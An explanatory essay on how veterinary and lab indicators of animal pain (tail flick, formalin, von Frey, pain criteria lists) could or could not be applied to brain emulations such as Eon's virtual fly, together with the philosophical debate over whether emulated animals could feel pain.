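# Animal pain indicators and their use on emulated animals in virtual environments

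## Pain, its signs and emulated animals

An indicator of pain is an observable sign whose presence or absence changes how likely it is that an animal is in pain. Veterinarians and animal welfare scientists rely on such signs because animals cannot describe what they feel. A mouse with a sore paw may narrow its eyes, keep its weight off the paw, avoid the place where it was injured, or drink water containing a painkiller. A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a brain, in most proposals neuron by neuron, and researchers can connect one to a simulated body in a simulated world. If anyone builds such a model of a mouse or a monkey, the signs used on live animals are the obvious place to start when asking whether it can be in pain. Some signs may not work on an emulation, because each depends on particular parts of the brain, the body and the surroundings,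 and the emulation may lack some of them. Nobody has yet emulated a mammal, so any claim about how a sign would work in an emulated mouse is an inference from live mice and existing models.

### Pain and nociception

The standard definition of pain, revised in 2020 by the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), is "an unpleasant sensory ..." that is associated with "actual or potential tissue damage", or that resembles such an experience. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) describes how a task force arrived at this wording. The 1979 definition ended with "described in terms of such damage", which implied that only creatures able to talk could be in pain. The task force first tried "perceived as such damage" but dropped it after critics warned that it might exclude newborns, people with severe intellectual disabilities and most animals.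 Peter Singer, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea, philosophers who advised the task force, objected that the old wording confused what it is to be in pain with how to tell whether someone is in pain. They suggested adding a list of verbal, physiological, behavioral and neural signs. The notes to the final definition contain no such list, but one of them states that an inability to communicate does not rule out pain in a human or a non-human animal.

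Nociception is the nervous system's detection and processing of harmful or potentially harmful stimuli, whether or not the animal feels anything. According to UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain*, it may raise blood pressure or trigger the reflex withdrawal of a limb, and neither response implies a sensation of pain. In a note to the IASP's taxonomy, which the Polish pain society PTBB reproduces, M. Devor describes the custom of writing "nociception" instead of "pain" when nobody can be sure that an animal feels anything.

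Pain and nociception can each occur without the other. People with phantom limb pain hurt in a limb they no longer have, while nociception often works below awareness, for instance by prompting a change of posture that prevents injury. *Pain Perception and Modulation* (van Strien and Hollmann, 2025), a review of the neurobiology, describes nociception as an input to the brain and pain as an output. In its notes, the IASP likewise warns against inferring pain solely from activity in sensory neurons. That warning matters more for an emulation than for a live animal, because a researcher can read out every neuron in an emulation and may be tempted to treat a burst of firing in the relevant neurons as proof of pain.

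Researchers also distinguish the affective component of pain, its unpleasantness, from its location, quality and intensity. Some patients with damage to the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, have a condition called pain asymbolia, in which they recognize a stimulus as painful but have no negative emotional reaction to it. Most of the moral concern about animal pain is about its unpleasantness, and a test that shows only that an animal has located a stimulus doesn't show whether the animal finds it unpleasant.

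### From the skin to the cortex and back

When a rat puts a hind paw on a hot plate, nociceptors with endings in the skin convert the intense heat into electrical signals. These sensory neurons also respond to intense pressure and chemical irritation. Their cell bodies sit in clusters beside the spinal cord, or near the brainstem for the face, and each neuron sends one branch of its axon to the tissue and another into the cord. The review *Injury-Driven Structural and Molecular Modifications in Nociceptors* reports that thinly insulated A-delta fibers, which carry sharp, well-localized pain, conduct signals at 5 to 35 meters per second, while uninsulated C fibers, which carry dull or burning pain, conduct them at 0.5 to 2 meters per second.

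Both kinds of fiber end in the dorsal horn, the rear part of the spinal cord's gray matter. A dense network of local neurons processes the signal there, and the output to the brain depends on the balance between excitation and inhibition. Inflammation or nerve injury can upset this balance, so that painful stimuli hurt more (hyperalgesia) or a light touch begins to hurt (allodynia).

Few neurons carry the output of lamina I, the surface layer of the dorsal horn, to the brain. In *A quantitative study of brainstem projections from lamina I neurons*, Polgár, Wright and Todd (2010) injected tracers into the brainstems of rats and counted the spinal neurons that had transported them back along their axons. They estimate that about 400 lamina I neurons on each side of one lumbar segment serving the hind limb project to the brain. Only about 5 percent of them reach the thalamus, a relay beneath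 the cortex, whereas tracer injected into the parabrachial area of the brainstem labels more than 95 percent, though some of that labeling may come from axons that only pass through the area. In a neck segment, the total is about 215, and 42 percent reach the thalamus. A model that sent heat signals from a hind paw directly to the thalamus would therefore bypass most of this layer's known route to the brain.

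In van Strien and Hollmann's account, the parabrachial complex acts as a general alarm system. It sends danger signals to the amygdala, where they contribute to learning about the threat, and it can trigger escape through other parts of the brainstem without help from higher regions. The thalamus distributes signals to the cortex through more tangled connections than older models described. Those models had three separate streams: one to the somatosensory cortex for the sensory side of pain, one to the cingulate cortex for its unpleasantness and one to the posterior insula for its intensity. People often still feel pain after large lesions, but brain regions are partly specialized. Damage to the anterior cingulate cortex reduces the unpleasantness of pain while leaving its sensory side intact, and when experimenters silenced certain neurons in the amygdalas of mice, the animals still detected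 noxious stimuli but showed less of the usual emotional behavior. No region processes only pain, so activity at a single site in an emulation could not settle whether it was in pain.

The brain also sends signals down to the spinal cord. The periaqueductal gray, in the midbrain, receives input from the cortex and amygdala and projects to the rostral ventromedial medulla, lower in the brainstem, which projects to the dorsal horn. Medullary neurons called ON cells strengthen nociceptive signals in the dorsal horn, and others called OFF cells weaken them. The locus coeruleus, the brain's main source of noradrenaline, has a similar effect, and opioid drugs relieve pain largely by acting on these descending pathways. An animal in mortal danger may show little reaction to a serious wound because the same controls suppress the incoming signal. The same burn can therefore produce a large response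 on one day and almost none on another, and an emulation without the descending controls would not reproduce that variation.

### Five families of signs

Scientists' indicators of animal pain fall into five broad families. Evoked responses are immediate reactions to a noxious stimulus applied by an experimenter, such as pulling a paw away from heat. Spontaneous behavior is what an animal does without prompting, such as grimacing, guarding a limb or neglecting its nest. Choices show what an animal will avoid or give up, as when a rat stays out of a chamber where it received shocks. Drug responses include changes after an animal receives an analgesic (painkiller) and its readiness to take the drug voluntarily. Bodily measures include heart rate, stress hormones and inflammation.

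The families of indicators depend on different parts of the pain pathway. A withdrawal reflex can run through the spinal cord alone, so it is weak evidence of felt pain, while learning to avoid a place requires memory and much more of the brain. An emulated brain without a spinal cord might be able to learn and choose while lacking the circuit for this reflex.

### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough recent survey of the technical side. Following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, it calls a model a simulation if the model matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes, and an emulation if it matches them by reproducing those causes, down to whatever level of biophysical detail the modeler has chosen. The report gives the example of a language model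 trained on someone's diary. The model may write like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one, since a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain behind it. Similarly, a program trained on films of injured mice could make a virtual mouse limp and squint convincingly without containing anything like a nociceptive pathway.

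*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) also defines a minimal brain emulation. According to the report's website, such a model must cover approximately all neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, include a diversity of cell types, represent each neuron at least as a single point that integrates its inputs, and run at the timescale of neuronal spiking. (The full report counts a model as "whole brain" at 90 percent of neurons, while the website requires 95 percent of neurons and of brain volume.) A model that meets these requirements is only a candidate, and how faithfully it matches a real brain is measured separately. The website's summary of the minimum does not mention a body, plasticity (the capacity of connections to change with experience) or neuromodulators (chemicals such as noradrenaline that alter how whole circuits respond), all of which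 bear on pain.

The report explicitly leaves out ethics and questions of consciousness, so it does not address whether an animal built by following its technical advice might suffer.

### Flies

The adult fruit fly is the most complex animal with a complete connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. The 2024 map of a female brain, which Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* puts at about 140,000 neurons, left out the ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord, but newer maps include it. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025; final version in *Cell*, September 2026) covers the brain and nerve cord of a male with 166,691 neurons, and *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) gives a figure of 125 million synaptic connections.

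A map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, published in *Nature* in June 2026, traces which muscles and organs the neurons serve. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes the map and the team's simulation of how signals would spread. Sensory neurons in a given body part had the most influence over the muscles and organs of that same part, and central brain regions had only weak influence. Rachel Wilson of Harvard, a member of the team, thinks that local loops probably drive most actions. This prediction from anatomy still needs to be tested in experiments, but if it holds, a fly emulation that includes only the brain leaves out the circuits most directly responsible for the animal's behavior.

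The best-known attempt to put a fly's brain into a virtual body does not emulate the nervous system below the neck. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, pauses to clean its antennae and eats. In its announcement, which Human Progress reprinted as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, the company credited the behaviors to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". A few days later it published a more careful technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

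The brain in that account is a network of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, taken from the female brain map. Each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The model sets whether each neuron excites or inhibits its targets based on the transmitter it releases, which earlier research had inferred from electron microscope images. The body is an existing physics model with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds the program converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain, reads a handful of neurons that descend toward the body, and moves the body accordingly. A real fly has more than 1,000 of these descending neurons. In the model, two types steer, another sets forward speed, and others trigger grooming.

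There is no nerve cord between those few neurons and the legs. Artificial networks trained to imitate the walking of real flies produce the leg movements, and Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect them. The visual system is connected but barely affects behavior. Eon says that internal state, hormones, plasticity and learning are "largely missing". It describes sensory inputs for taste, smell, vision and touch on the antennae, but none from nociceptors.

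The brain meets several of Zanichelli and colleagues' conditions for a minimal emulation. Under their definitions the walking is a simulation, because it matches a real fly's movements without the circuits that normally produce them. The fly would be nearly useless as a subject for pain tests. It has no way to receive a noxious stimulus, and because it hardly learns, its failure to avoid a place where something bad had happened would not be evidence for or against pain.

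Other researchers soon questioned how much the brain contributes. Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and colleagues connected a model of a nematode worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the hybrid walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus suggests that any random network attached this way might walk too. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the State of Brain Emulation report, concedes in the article that Eon's model is "not a full blown copy of a fly". According to the article, Eon joined the brain and body using deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, but Eon itself describes hand-set links and imitation. Either way, the training accounts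 for the smooth walking, so the walking is poor evidence that the brain is accurate.

### Mice and primates

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as the fly model. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece anyone has mapped densely is one cubic millimeter of visual cortex, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses. Human proofreaders have checked only a small fraction of those neurons. The piece is about 0.2 percent of the brain, and the visual cortex is not one of the main regions in the pain pathway. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimeters. Startbase's *Neuroscience & AI* reports that Eon hopes to emulate a mouse and eventually a human, but no connectome of either exists.

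In November 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese partners announced a larger simulation, of the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses running on the supercomputer Fugaku. They built it from databases of cell types and connections, not from a complete wiring diagram of one animal. The model includes only the cortex, so it lacks the nociceptors, dorsal horn and parabrachial complex through which a noxious signal could arrive. Zanichelli and colleagues consider computing power a less fundamental limit than the shortage of data, above all the scarcity of recordings and wiring maps from the same individual.

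There is less data for monkeys. Zanichelli and colleagues do not cover marmosets or macaques. *Single-neuron projectomes of macaque prefrontal cortex reveal refined axon targeting and arborization* traces where the axons of 2,231 neurons go, which helps show which regions communicate but does not map synapses. *Multimodal brain cell atlas across adult macaque lifespan* (2026) catalogs gene activity in almost three million cell nuclei from eight brain regions of 23 female macaques. It could help a modeler choose realistic cell types, but it does not show how the cells connect.

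The largest densely mapped sample of primate brain is about a cubic millimeter of human temporal cortex, in which proofreaders had fully checked 104 neurons by the time of the 2025 report. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that scientists intend to collect over five years. A model that learns to reproduce recordings counts as a simulation under the definitions above unless someone shows that its internal causes also match the brain's.

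## Checking whether a sign of pain can carry over

When a rat pulls its tail away from a hot lamp, the movement is the last step in a sequence that begins at the skin. An emulated rat might fail to move because the heat never reached its sensory neurons, or because it had no spinal cord or no tail. None of these would be evidence that it felt no pain. A researcher therefore has to find out which steps the emulation contains before interpreting any sign.

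### Six links and four results

The check used here divides the sequence into six links:

- Stimulus: the heat, pressure, injury or disease that starts the response.
- Sensor: the nociceptors or other sensory neurons that detect it.
- Central processing: the circuits in the spinal cord and brain that turn the incoming signal into a response.
- Outgoing command: the neural activity that would drive a muscle, gland or organ.
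- Effector: the muscle, gland or organ itself.
- Surroundings: whatever the response needs in the outside world, such as a chamber to avoid or material for a nest.

For each link, the researcher asks whether the emulation has it and whether it has the same causes as in the animal. For example, trained networks move the legs of Eon's virtual fly, so a limp would be better evidence about the training than about the fly's brain.

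The check has four possible results:

- A researcher can observe the sign as in the animal, because all six links are present and work in the same way.
- A researcher can read only the outgoing command. The emulation computes the response but has no muscle, gland or suitable surroundings in which to carry it out.
- The sign needs an added component, such as a set of model nociceptors or a virtual face. The result then depends partly on how well the component works, and the researcher has to show that the component doesn't produce the sign by itself.
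- The sign is unavailable. So much of the sequence is missing that filling the gaps would amount to building a separate model of the sign.

The same emulation can get different results for different signs, and one sign can get different results in different emulations.

### The tail flick

The tail flick is among the simplest tests of nociception. *Mode of delivery alters sensitivity to thermal and chemical stimuli* describes a version in which experimenters gently restrained a rat, shone radiant heat on the base of its tail and timed how long the rat took to pull its tail away. They repeated the measurement three times, two minutes apart, with a limit of 12 seconds to avoid injuring the tissue. A longer delay, such as after a dose of morphine, means a weaker response.

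| Link | In a live rat | What an emulation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Radiant heat on the tail | A heat source and a model of how skin warms, or nociceptor activity that the researcher supplies directly |
| Sensor | Nociceptors in the skin of the tail | Model nociceptors with realistic thresholds |
| Central processing | A reflex circuit in the lower spinal cord, adjusted by signals from the brainstem | A spinal cord and a brainstem connected to it |
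| Outgoing command | Firing of motor neurons in the lower spinal cord | The same motor neurons |
| Effector | Tail muscles | A jointed tail that the motor neurons can move |
| Surroundings | A beam that the tail can escape | A virtual beam with the same property |

The simulated mouse cortex that the Allen Institute and its partners ran on Fugaku contains none of these links, so it cannot produce a tail flick. If an emulation included the brain, spinal cord and model nociceptors but no body, a researcher could still read the command in the motor neurons and time it. Running the test as it is done in a rat would also require a working tail.

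A brain-only emulation would not contain the outgoing command for a tail flick, because the motor neurons that move the tail are in the spinal cord. It could include the motor neurons for the face, which are in the brainstem. A researcher could add a model of the spinal cord, but a rat whose cord has been severed from its brain still flicks its tail. The model could therefore produce a normal flick with the emulated brain switched off, so the researcher would have tested only the added cord.

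The brain does influence the timing of the tail flick. Damage to the rostral ventromedial medulla, or to the tracts that carry its signals down the spinal cord, weakens morphine's effect on the reflex. If an emulated brain were connected to a spinal cord model, a change in the delay might show that the brain's descending controls worked. That would be useful evidence of the emulation's accuracy, but weak evidence of pain.

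### Responses without a forebrain

Researchers have learned how much of a rat's response to injury depends on its brain by cutting the nervous system at different levels. In a spinalized rat, the cut separates the spinal cord from the brain. In a decerebrate rat, it separates the brainstem from the forebrain, which includes the cortex, amygdala and thalamus.

Much of this work uses the formalin test, which produces a longer and more organized response than the tail flick. An experimenter injects dilute formaldehyde into a rat's paw, and the rat flinches, licks and bites the paw. The response comes in two phases, one in the first ten minutes after the injection and another from about 15 minutes to an hour. According to *Standardization of the rat paw formalin test for the evaluation of analgesics*, cutting the spinal cord abolished the late phase but only partly reduced early flinching. The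 late behavior therefore seems to require processing above the cut, though the operation also removes descending signals that might keep the cord's circuits responsive.

Neurons below the cut can still fire. *Second phase of formalin‐induced excitation of spinal dorsal horn neurons* reports recordings from single neurons in anesthetized rats with spinal cords cut at chest level. The neurons had a second phase of firing, and blocking the sciatic nerve, which carries signals from the leg, reversed it. Signals from the injured paw apparently sustained the firing. A researcher who looked only at these neurons in an emulation could find a convincing late phase in a model that could not produce the late behavior.

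The late behavior doesn't seem to require a forebrain either. *Neural mechanisms of pain and opioid analgesia in the formalin test* (1992), a McGill University thesis, used cuts at successive levels and concluded that the behavioral response to formalin "is complete within the brainstem". But morphine no longer suppressed the response in rats with a cut just above the pons, part of the brainstem. So an emulated rat that licked an injured paw would not show that its forebrain was doing anything. A normal reduction in licking after simulated morphine would be somewhat better evidence that it was.

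Even learning can occur without the brain. James Grau and colleagues experimented on spinalized rats, whose spinal cords had been cut off from the brain. Rats that received a shock to a hind leg whenever it was extended learned to keep the leg flexed, which reduced their exposure. Rats that received the same shocks regardless of leg position did not learn this. Learning to avoid a shock is therefore not enough to establish that an animal, or an emulation, felt it.

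These experiments show only that certain responses can't be used to tell a rat with a forebrain from a rat without one. They don't prove that a decerebrate rat feels nothing. *Developing Valid Behavioural Indicators of Animal Pain* (Irvine, 2020) notes that relatively few researchers are persuaded that consciousness requires a cortex, and that some think other brain structures could support it.

A researcher could ask the same question about an emulation by disabling the forebrain in a copy and repeating the test. If the sign did not change, it would be poor evidence about what the forebrain contributes.

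### Criteria for animal pain

Whether fish, crabs and octopuses can feel pain is disputed, so scientists who study them have had to decide which responses count as evidence of it. They give little weight to reflexes in their lists of indicators.

*Defining and assessing animal pain* (Sneddon, Elwood and colleagues, 2014) sets out 17 criteria for pain under two principles. A potentially painful event should affect the whole animal differently from a harmless one, and it should change what the animal is motivated to do. Some criteria concern anatomy and physiology, such as nociceptors, processing in brain areas that regulate motivation, and stress responses. Others concern behavior that is harder to explain as a reflex, such as taking painkillers voluntarily, making sacrifices to obtain them or to avoid the stimulus, and performing worse at other tasks. Sneddon and colleagues think the criteria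 can establish pain "beyond a reasonable doubt".

Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, used a shorter list with four colleagues in a 2021 review of sentience (the capacity for feelings such as pain) in octopuses, crabs and their relatives. Three of its eight criteria are anatomical: nociceptors, brain regions that integrate information from different senses, and pathways between the two. The others are that

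- painkillers, anesthetics or the animal's own neurotransmitters alter its responses;
- it trades off avoiding harm against gaining a reward;
- it protects or tends the injured part of its body in a flexible way;
- it learns associations that go beyond becoming more or less sensitive to a repeated stimulus; and
- it values painkillers when it is injured.

The two lists overlap heavily, but the shorter one leaves out stress physiology and is stricter about learning.

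If engineers copy a mouse's whole nervous system, the copy will meet the anatomical criteria for pain by design, so those criteria test whether the copy is accurate. An emulation of only the brain would fail the criterion for nociceptors, but phantom limb pain suggests that this would not rule out pain. The behavioral criteria are more informative if the emulation has the connections each behavior requires.

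Irvine argues that many criteria for pain, as scientists usually state them, are too easy to meet. Her contrast case is the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. She assumes that it has no conscious experience, though she admits that this may beg the question. The worm moves its whole body away from a noxious stimulus, so on that assumption a whole-animal response isn't enough to show pain. Nociceptors also become more sensitive around an injury, which helps protect the site whether or not the animal feels anything. Together with learning in the spinal cord, these examples suggest that nociception alone could meet a loosely worded definition of pain.

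Irvine concedes that this reading is uncharitable, since the experiments often set a higher bar than the written criteria. She proposes centering the criteria on decisions that integrate several kinds of information and on flexible, lasting learning. This makes the criteria stricter, but it also ties them to a theory of what consciousness does, and researchers have not agreed on one. On her approach, an emulated mouse's choice between food and safety would count for much more than a tail flick.

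### The argument from analogy

Suppose that an emulated mouse shows a sign that passes the check at every link. The case for treating the sign as evidence of pain then runs as follows:

1. In a live mouse, the sign makes it more likely that the mouse is in pain.
2. It does so because processes in the mouse's nervous system produce both the pain and the sign.
3. The emulation reproduces those processes.
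4. Reproducing them in software is enough to reproduce the pain.
5. Therefore, the sign makes it more likely that the emulation is in pain.

The statement about live mice is well supported, but it assumes that mice can feel pain, which scientists rarely need to defend. Irvine distinguishes signs that track pain in an animal already known to be capable of it from signs that an animal has that capacity. If nociception and pain usually rise and fall together in rats, a purely nociceptive response can track their pain reliably. In her example, facial grimacing probably tracks how much pain a rat is in, but because it resembles a reflex, it is very poor evidence that rats can feel pain at all. For an emulated rat, the capacity to feel pain is itself in doubt.

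The claim about shared causes fails for some signs. The circuit behind a tail flick can work without whatever parts of the brain produce pain, so an emulation could copy the circuit without copying the pain. The claim is more plausible for a choice that weighs pain against food, because the animal has to represent how bad the stimulus is to compare it with the food.

Whether the emulation reproduces the relevant processes is mostly an empirical question, and checking the six links is a way to answer it. The last step, from reproduced processes to reproduced pain, is philosophical. It relies on functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of its causes and effects, not the material that realizes it.

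Observing a squint in an emulated mouse can't settle whether the squint indicates pain. If functionalism is true, a faithful copy of a mouse in pain has both the pain and the squint, but if functionalism is false, the copy may have only the squint. The copy would behave the same either way, because it was built to reproduce the causes of the behavior. Signs can still show whether an emulation's pain pathways work and, if it can feel pain, when it is probably in pain.

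### Sandberg's principle

Anders Sandberg, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, has proposed a way to act without settling the matter. His *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes a "principle of analogy" for judging the treatment of virtual animals. As quoted by BioEdge, a bioethics news site, the principle is that people should assume an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, then under this principle people should avoid pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse.

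Sandberg says that emulated mice could feel pain, but he does not claim to have shown that they do. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he said that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer and that there is no easy way to prove it, and he called his approach "better safe than sorry". He thinks a human emulation might provide the first philosophically relevant evidence, because people could ask it whether it was conscious or in pain.

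The principle supplies the assumption that Irvine's distinction shows to be missing, which is that an emulated mouse may be capable of pain. Once a researcher assumes this for the sake of caution, they can use signs that track pain in live mice to decide when to stop an experiment. But they can't later cite those signs as proof that the emulated mouse can feel pain, because interpreting the signs that way depended on the assumption.

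Sandberg also suggests preventing suffering by giving virtual painkillers or by leaving the pain systems out of the emulation. Leaving them out would make the signs harder to interpret. If engineers removed part of the pathway and the emulated mouse stopped reacting to injury, they would have to find out whether they had removed the pain or only its expression. For example, a cut between the brain and the spinal cord would abolish many reactions to a stimulus to the head without necessarily changing how the brain processed it.

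### Doubts about functionalism

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, makes the most sustained case for doubting that an emulation would have the original's experiences. He argues that functionalism is attractive for beliefs, because a state that no perception caused and that never influenced reasoning or action would hardly count as a belief. Functionalism is less obviously true of experiences such as seeing green. Pain, or at least its unpleasantness, seems closer to seeing green than to a belief.

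Mandelbaum compares three theories of what makes a mental state conscious. In higher-order thought theory, a state is conscious when another thought is about it. In global workspace theory, it is conscious when many other processes, such as reasoning and speech, can use it. Software could in principle satisfy either condition. According to the biological theory, which he associates with the philosopher Ned Block, consciousness depends on the particular physical makeup of brains, including the way they convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If the biological theory is right, a computer could reproduce all the functional relations in a mouse's brain without producing any pain.

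One argument for the biological theory comes from a memory experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. Without a cue, they can name only three or four letters in total. If a cue afterward shows them which row to report, they can name three or four letters from that row, whichever it is. Block infers that they consciously saw more letters than they could access, which would be a problem for any theory that equates consciousness with access. Other philosophers and psychologists dispute this. Block also appeals to the difficulty of explaining how any physical state could be an experience, but Mandelbaum doubts that this helps, because the biological theory has the same difficulty.

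Mandelbaum's other main argument is that a connectome leaves out details that may matter. It omits hormones from the adrenal glands and sex organs, as well as neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine, which in *C. elegans* affect every neuron and synapse. A functionalist might therefore have to become what he calls a "subneural functionalist" and hold that the relevant functions lie below the level of neurons, perhaps far below. An emulation would then need much more data than a wiring diagram provides.

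This argument is strong against models such as Eon's fly, which consists of simple neurons joined by a connectome, but weaker against emulation in general. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) quotes Sandberg's definition of emulation, which calls for a model of the brain's physiology faithful enough to have essentially the same causal structure. Such a model could include neuromodulators and hormones if they proved necessary. Carboncopies, which promotes research on brain emulation, states the underlying assumption that there must be some level of detail below which the remaining details can be ignored. The descending controls on pain depend heavily on noradrenaline and opioids, so there would be particular reason to include them in an emulation intended for pain research.

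*J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, replies that two of Mandelbaum's three main claims are true but long known and that the third is false. The claims' consequences matter more here than their novelty. A more detailed emulation would answer the objection about neuromodulators, but no amount of detail in a conventional computer model would satisfy someone who thinks pain requires living tissue or something physically like it.

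Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory remains a serious possibility. He also suggests that motivation may require feeling, so an emulation without feelings might do nothing on its own. Someone who accepted this would have a reason to think that an emulated mouse felt something if it gave up food to avoid a noxious stimulus. A critic could reply that the same neural causes would drive the behavior with or without any feeling.

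Sandberg grants that emulation's feasibility depends on functionalism and other unproven assumptions, and proposes using emulation research to test them. Building an emulated mouse could show that a given level of detail is enough to reproduce a mouse's behavior, but it is much harder to see how it could show that the same level is enough for experience.

### Acting under uncertainty

Several philosophers think precaution is reasonable even if these doubts remain. Chomanski thinks emulation is likely enough to succeed to warrant serious ethical thought, and notes that researchers who can't tell when a system has become conscious might also fail to notice that it is suffering. *The Interests of Digital Minds* (Bostrom, 2018) compares the situation to that of two exterminators who are about to fumigate a sealed building when one of them hears what might be a knock from inside. Their uncertainty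 about the sound would be a reason to check before releasing the gas.

Bostrom suggests that something like the rules for animal research might apply to some digital creatures. Those rules are to replace animals where possible, use fewer of them and reduce their suffering. But he warns that digital minds may differ from animal minds in ways that make animal guidelines inappropriate. This warning limits Sandberg's principle. An emulation with a missing spinal cord, a crude body or an inaccurate stress system differs from the original animal, and it could be worse off in ways that the original animal's signs of pain would not show.

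*Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2025) proposes a way to decide what to do before anyone settles the theory of consciousness. It replaces the question "Is it sentient?" with whether a system is "a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither". A sentience candidate is a system that people have reason to think may be sentient, while an investigation priority is one that needs further research first. According to *The edge of sentience in AI*, a blogger's summary of Birch's book, he regards whole-brain emulation as a source of risk. He began to take artificial sentience seriously after learning about OpenWorm, a project to emulate *C. elegans*, and about a Lego robot that behaved like a worm when it ran a version of the model.

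Birch classes the living worm as an investigation priority, whereas Irvine assumes for the sake of her argument that it feels nothing. If an emulation belonged in at least as high a category as the animal it copied, an accurate emulated mouse would be a sentience candidate, because scientists widely accept that mice feel pain. The case would be weaker for a model of only part of the mouse's brain, and would depend on which parts were included and what they could do.

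## Noxious stimuli, nociceptors and the spinal cord

Tests of evoked responses in a virtual habitat require model nociceptors and a model spinal cord as well as a stimulus. A programmer can make a floor hot by changing a number, but a reaction or its absence is evidence of something only if the heat excites the nociceptors in a realistic pattern and the spinal cord processes their signals.

### Five evoked tests

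Four of the most common pain tests on rodents use pressure or heat. *Methods Used to Evaluate Pain Behaviors in Rodents* (Deuis, Dvorakova and Vetter, 2017) describes how laboratories run them. The formalin test uses a chemical irritant.

| Test | Stimulus | Response | Level of the nervous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Frey | A thin filament against the sole of a hind paw | Withdrawing, licking or shaking the paw | Spinal cord may be enough for simple withdrawal |
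| Hargreaves | A beam of heat through a glass floor onto one hind paw | Time until the animal withdraws the paw | Spinal cord, probably with the brain |
| Hot plate | A metal floor at 50 to 55 °C | Time until the animal licks or lifts a paw, stamps or jumps | Brain and spinal cord |
| Tail flick | A beam of light, or water at 46 to 52 °C, on the tail | Time until the tail moves | Spinal cord, with more influence from the brain when heating is slow |
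| Formalin | An injection into a paw | Flinching, licking and biting for up to an hour | Partly spinal at first, with the brainstem needed later |

The filaments in the von Frey test press on a mouse's paw with a force of 0.2 to 13.7 millinewtons, which doesn't normally hurt. If an injured mouse withdraws from a filament it used to ignore, researchers conclude that it has allodynia. In one common strain, mice withdraw from the filaments half the time at a force of about 0.6 to 1 gram. Electronic devices, which press a single stiff probe harder and harder, give thresholds of about 4 or 6 grams in the same strain, and it is unclear whether the two methods excite different sensory neurons. An emulated mouse with a threshold of 5 grams could therefore be normal or badly insensitive, depending on which device the programmer simulated.

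Rats with a severed spinal cord do not withdraw their hind legs from a hot plate, which is evidence that the hot plate test involves the brain. Deuis and colleagues extend this conclusion to other tests that heat the paws, including the Hargreaves test. This seems less certain, because they also note that withdrawing a squeezed paw can count as a spinal reflex, and pulling one paw away from a heat beam is a similar movement. Rodents also react sooner when they are put back on a hot plate, apparently because they have learned what to expect. An emulation without plasticity would not show this change, even if its first response was accurate.

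None of these tests measures pain that an animal has when nobody is touching it. Fisher, Lanigan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Preclinical Neuropathic Pain Assessment* that von Frey results are often a poor measure of ongoing neuropathic pain (pain from damage to the sensory nervous system). They think heavy reliance on reflexes helps explain why many drugs that worked in rodents failed in patients.

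### How a nociceptor turns heat into spikes

In a Hargreaves test, the lamp warms the skin, and the warmth opens ion channels in the endings of nociceptors. One of the main heat-sensitive channels is TRPV1, which also responds to capsaicin, the substance that makes chilies hot. *An open-source framework for predicting ultrasound neuromodulation* (2026) includes an equation for the fraction of TRPV1 channels that are open at a temperature of *T* degrees Celsius:

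$$P(T) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(43 - T)/1.5}}$$

About 2 percent of the channels are open at 37 °C, half at 43 °C and 94 percent at 47 °C. The model calculates the current by multiplying the fraction of open channels by their maximum conductance and by the difference between the cell's voltage and the voltage at which no current would flow. The 43 °C midpoint comes from experiments. The developers chose the value 1.5, which sets the steepness of the curve, to make the channel at least as sensitive to warming as experiments had found.

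*T* has to be the temperature at the nerve ending, which differs from the temperature at the surface of the skin. *A Probabilistic Model for Estimating the Depth and Threshold Temperature* (Dezhdar, Moshourab and colleagues, 2015) explains that researchers cannot measure it directly and have to estimate it from how deep the ending lies. The speed of heating also matters, because in anesthetized rats fast heating activates A-delta fibers and slow heating activates C fibers. A virtual lamp that warmed the skin instantly might therefore excite the wrong fibers.

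Pressure is harder to model than heat because researchers know less about the channels involved. PIEZO2, the main channel for light touch, also occurs in some nociceptors. According to the review *Piezo2 in Mechanosensory Biology*, mice that lack it in many sensory neurons lose much of their response to gentle touch but less of their response to noxious pressure, so other channels must contribute. The pressure threshold can also change. *Modulation of ion channels as emerging therapeutic targets* reports that most PIEZO2 channels cannot open at a neuron's resting voltage, which keeps nociceptors from responding to harmless contact. Anything that shifts the voltage, such as inflammation, can make them easier to open.

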